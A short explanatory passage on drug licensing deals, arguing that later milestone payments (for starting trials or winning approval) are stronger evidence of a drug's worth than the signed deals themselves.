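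Later milestone payments will be better evidence than the signed deals, because a partner makes them only when a drug reaches an agreed stage. A payment for starting a trial shows that the partner still wants the drug, but the drug must have worked to earn a payment for approval.
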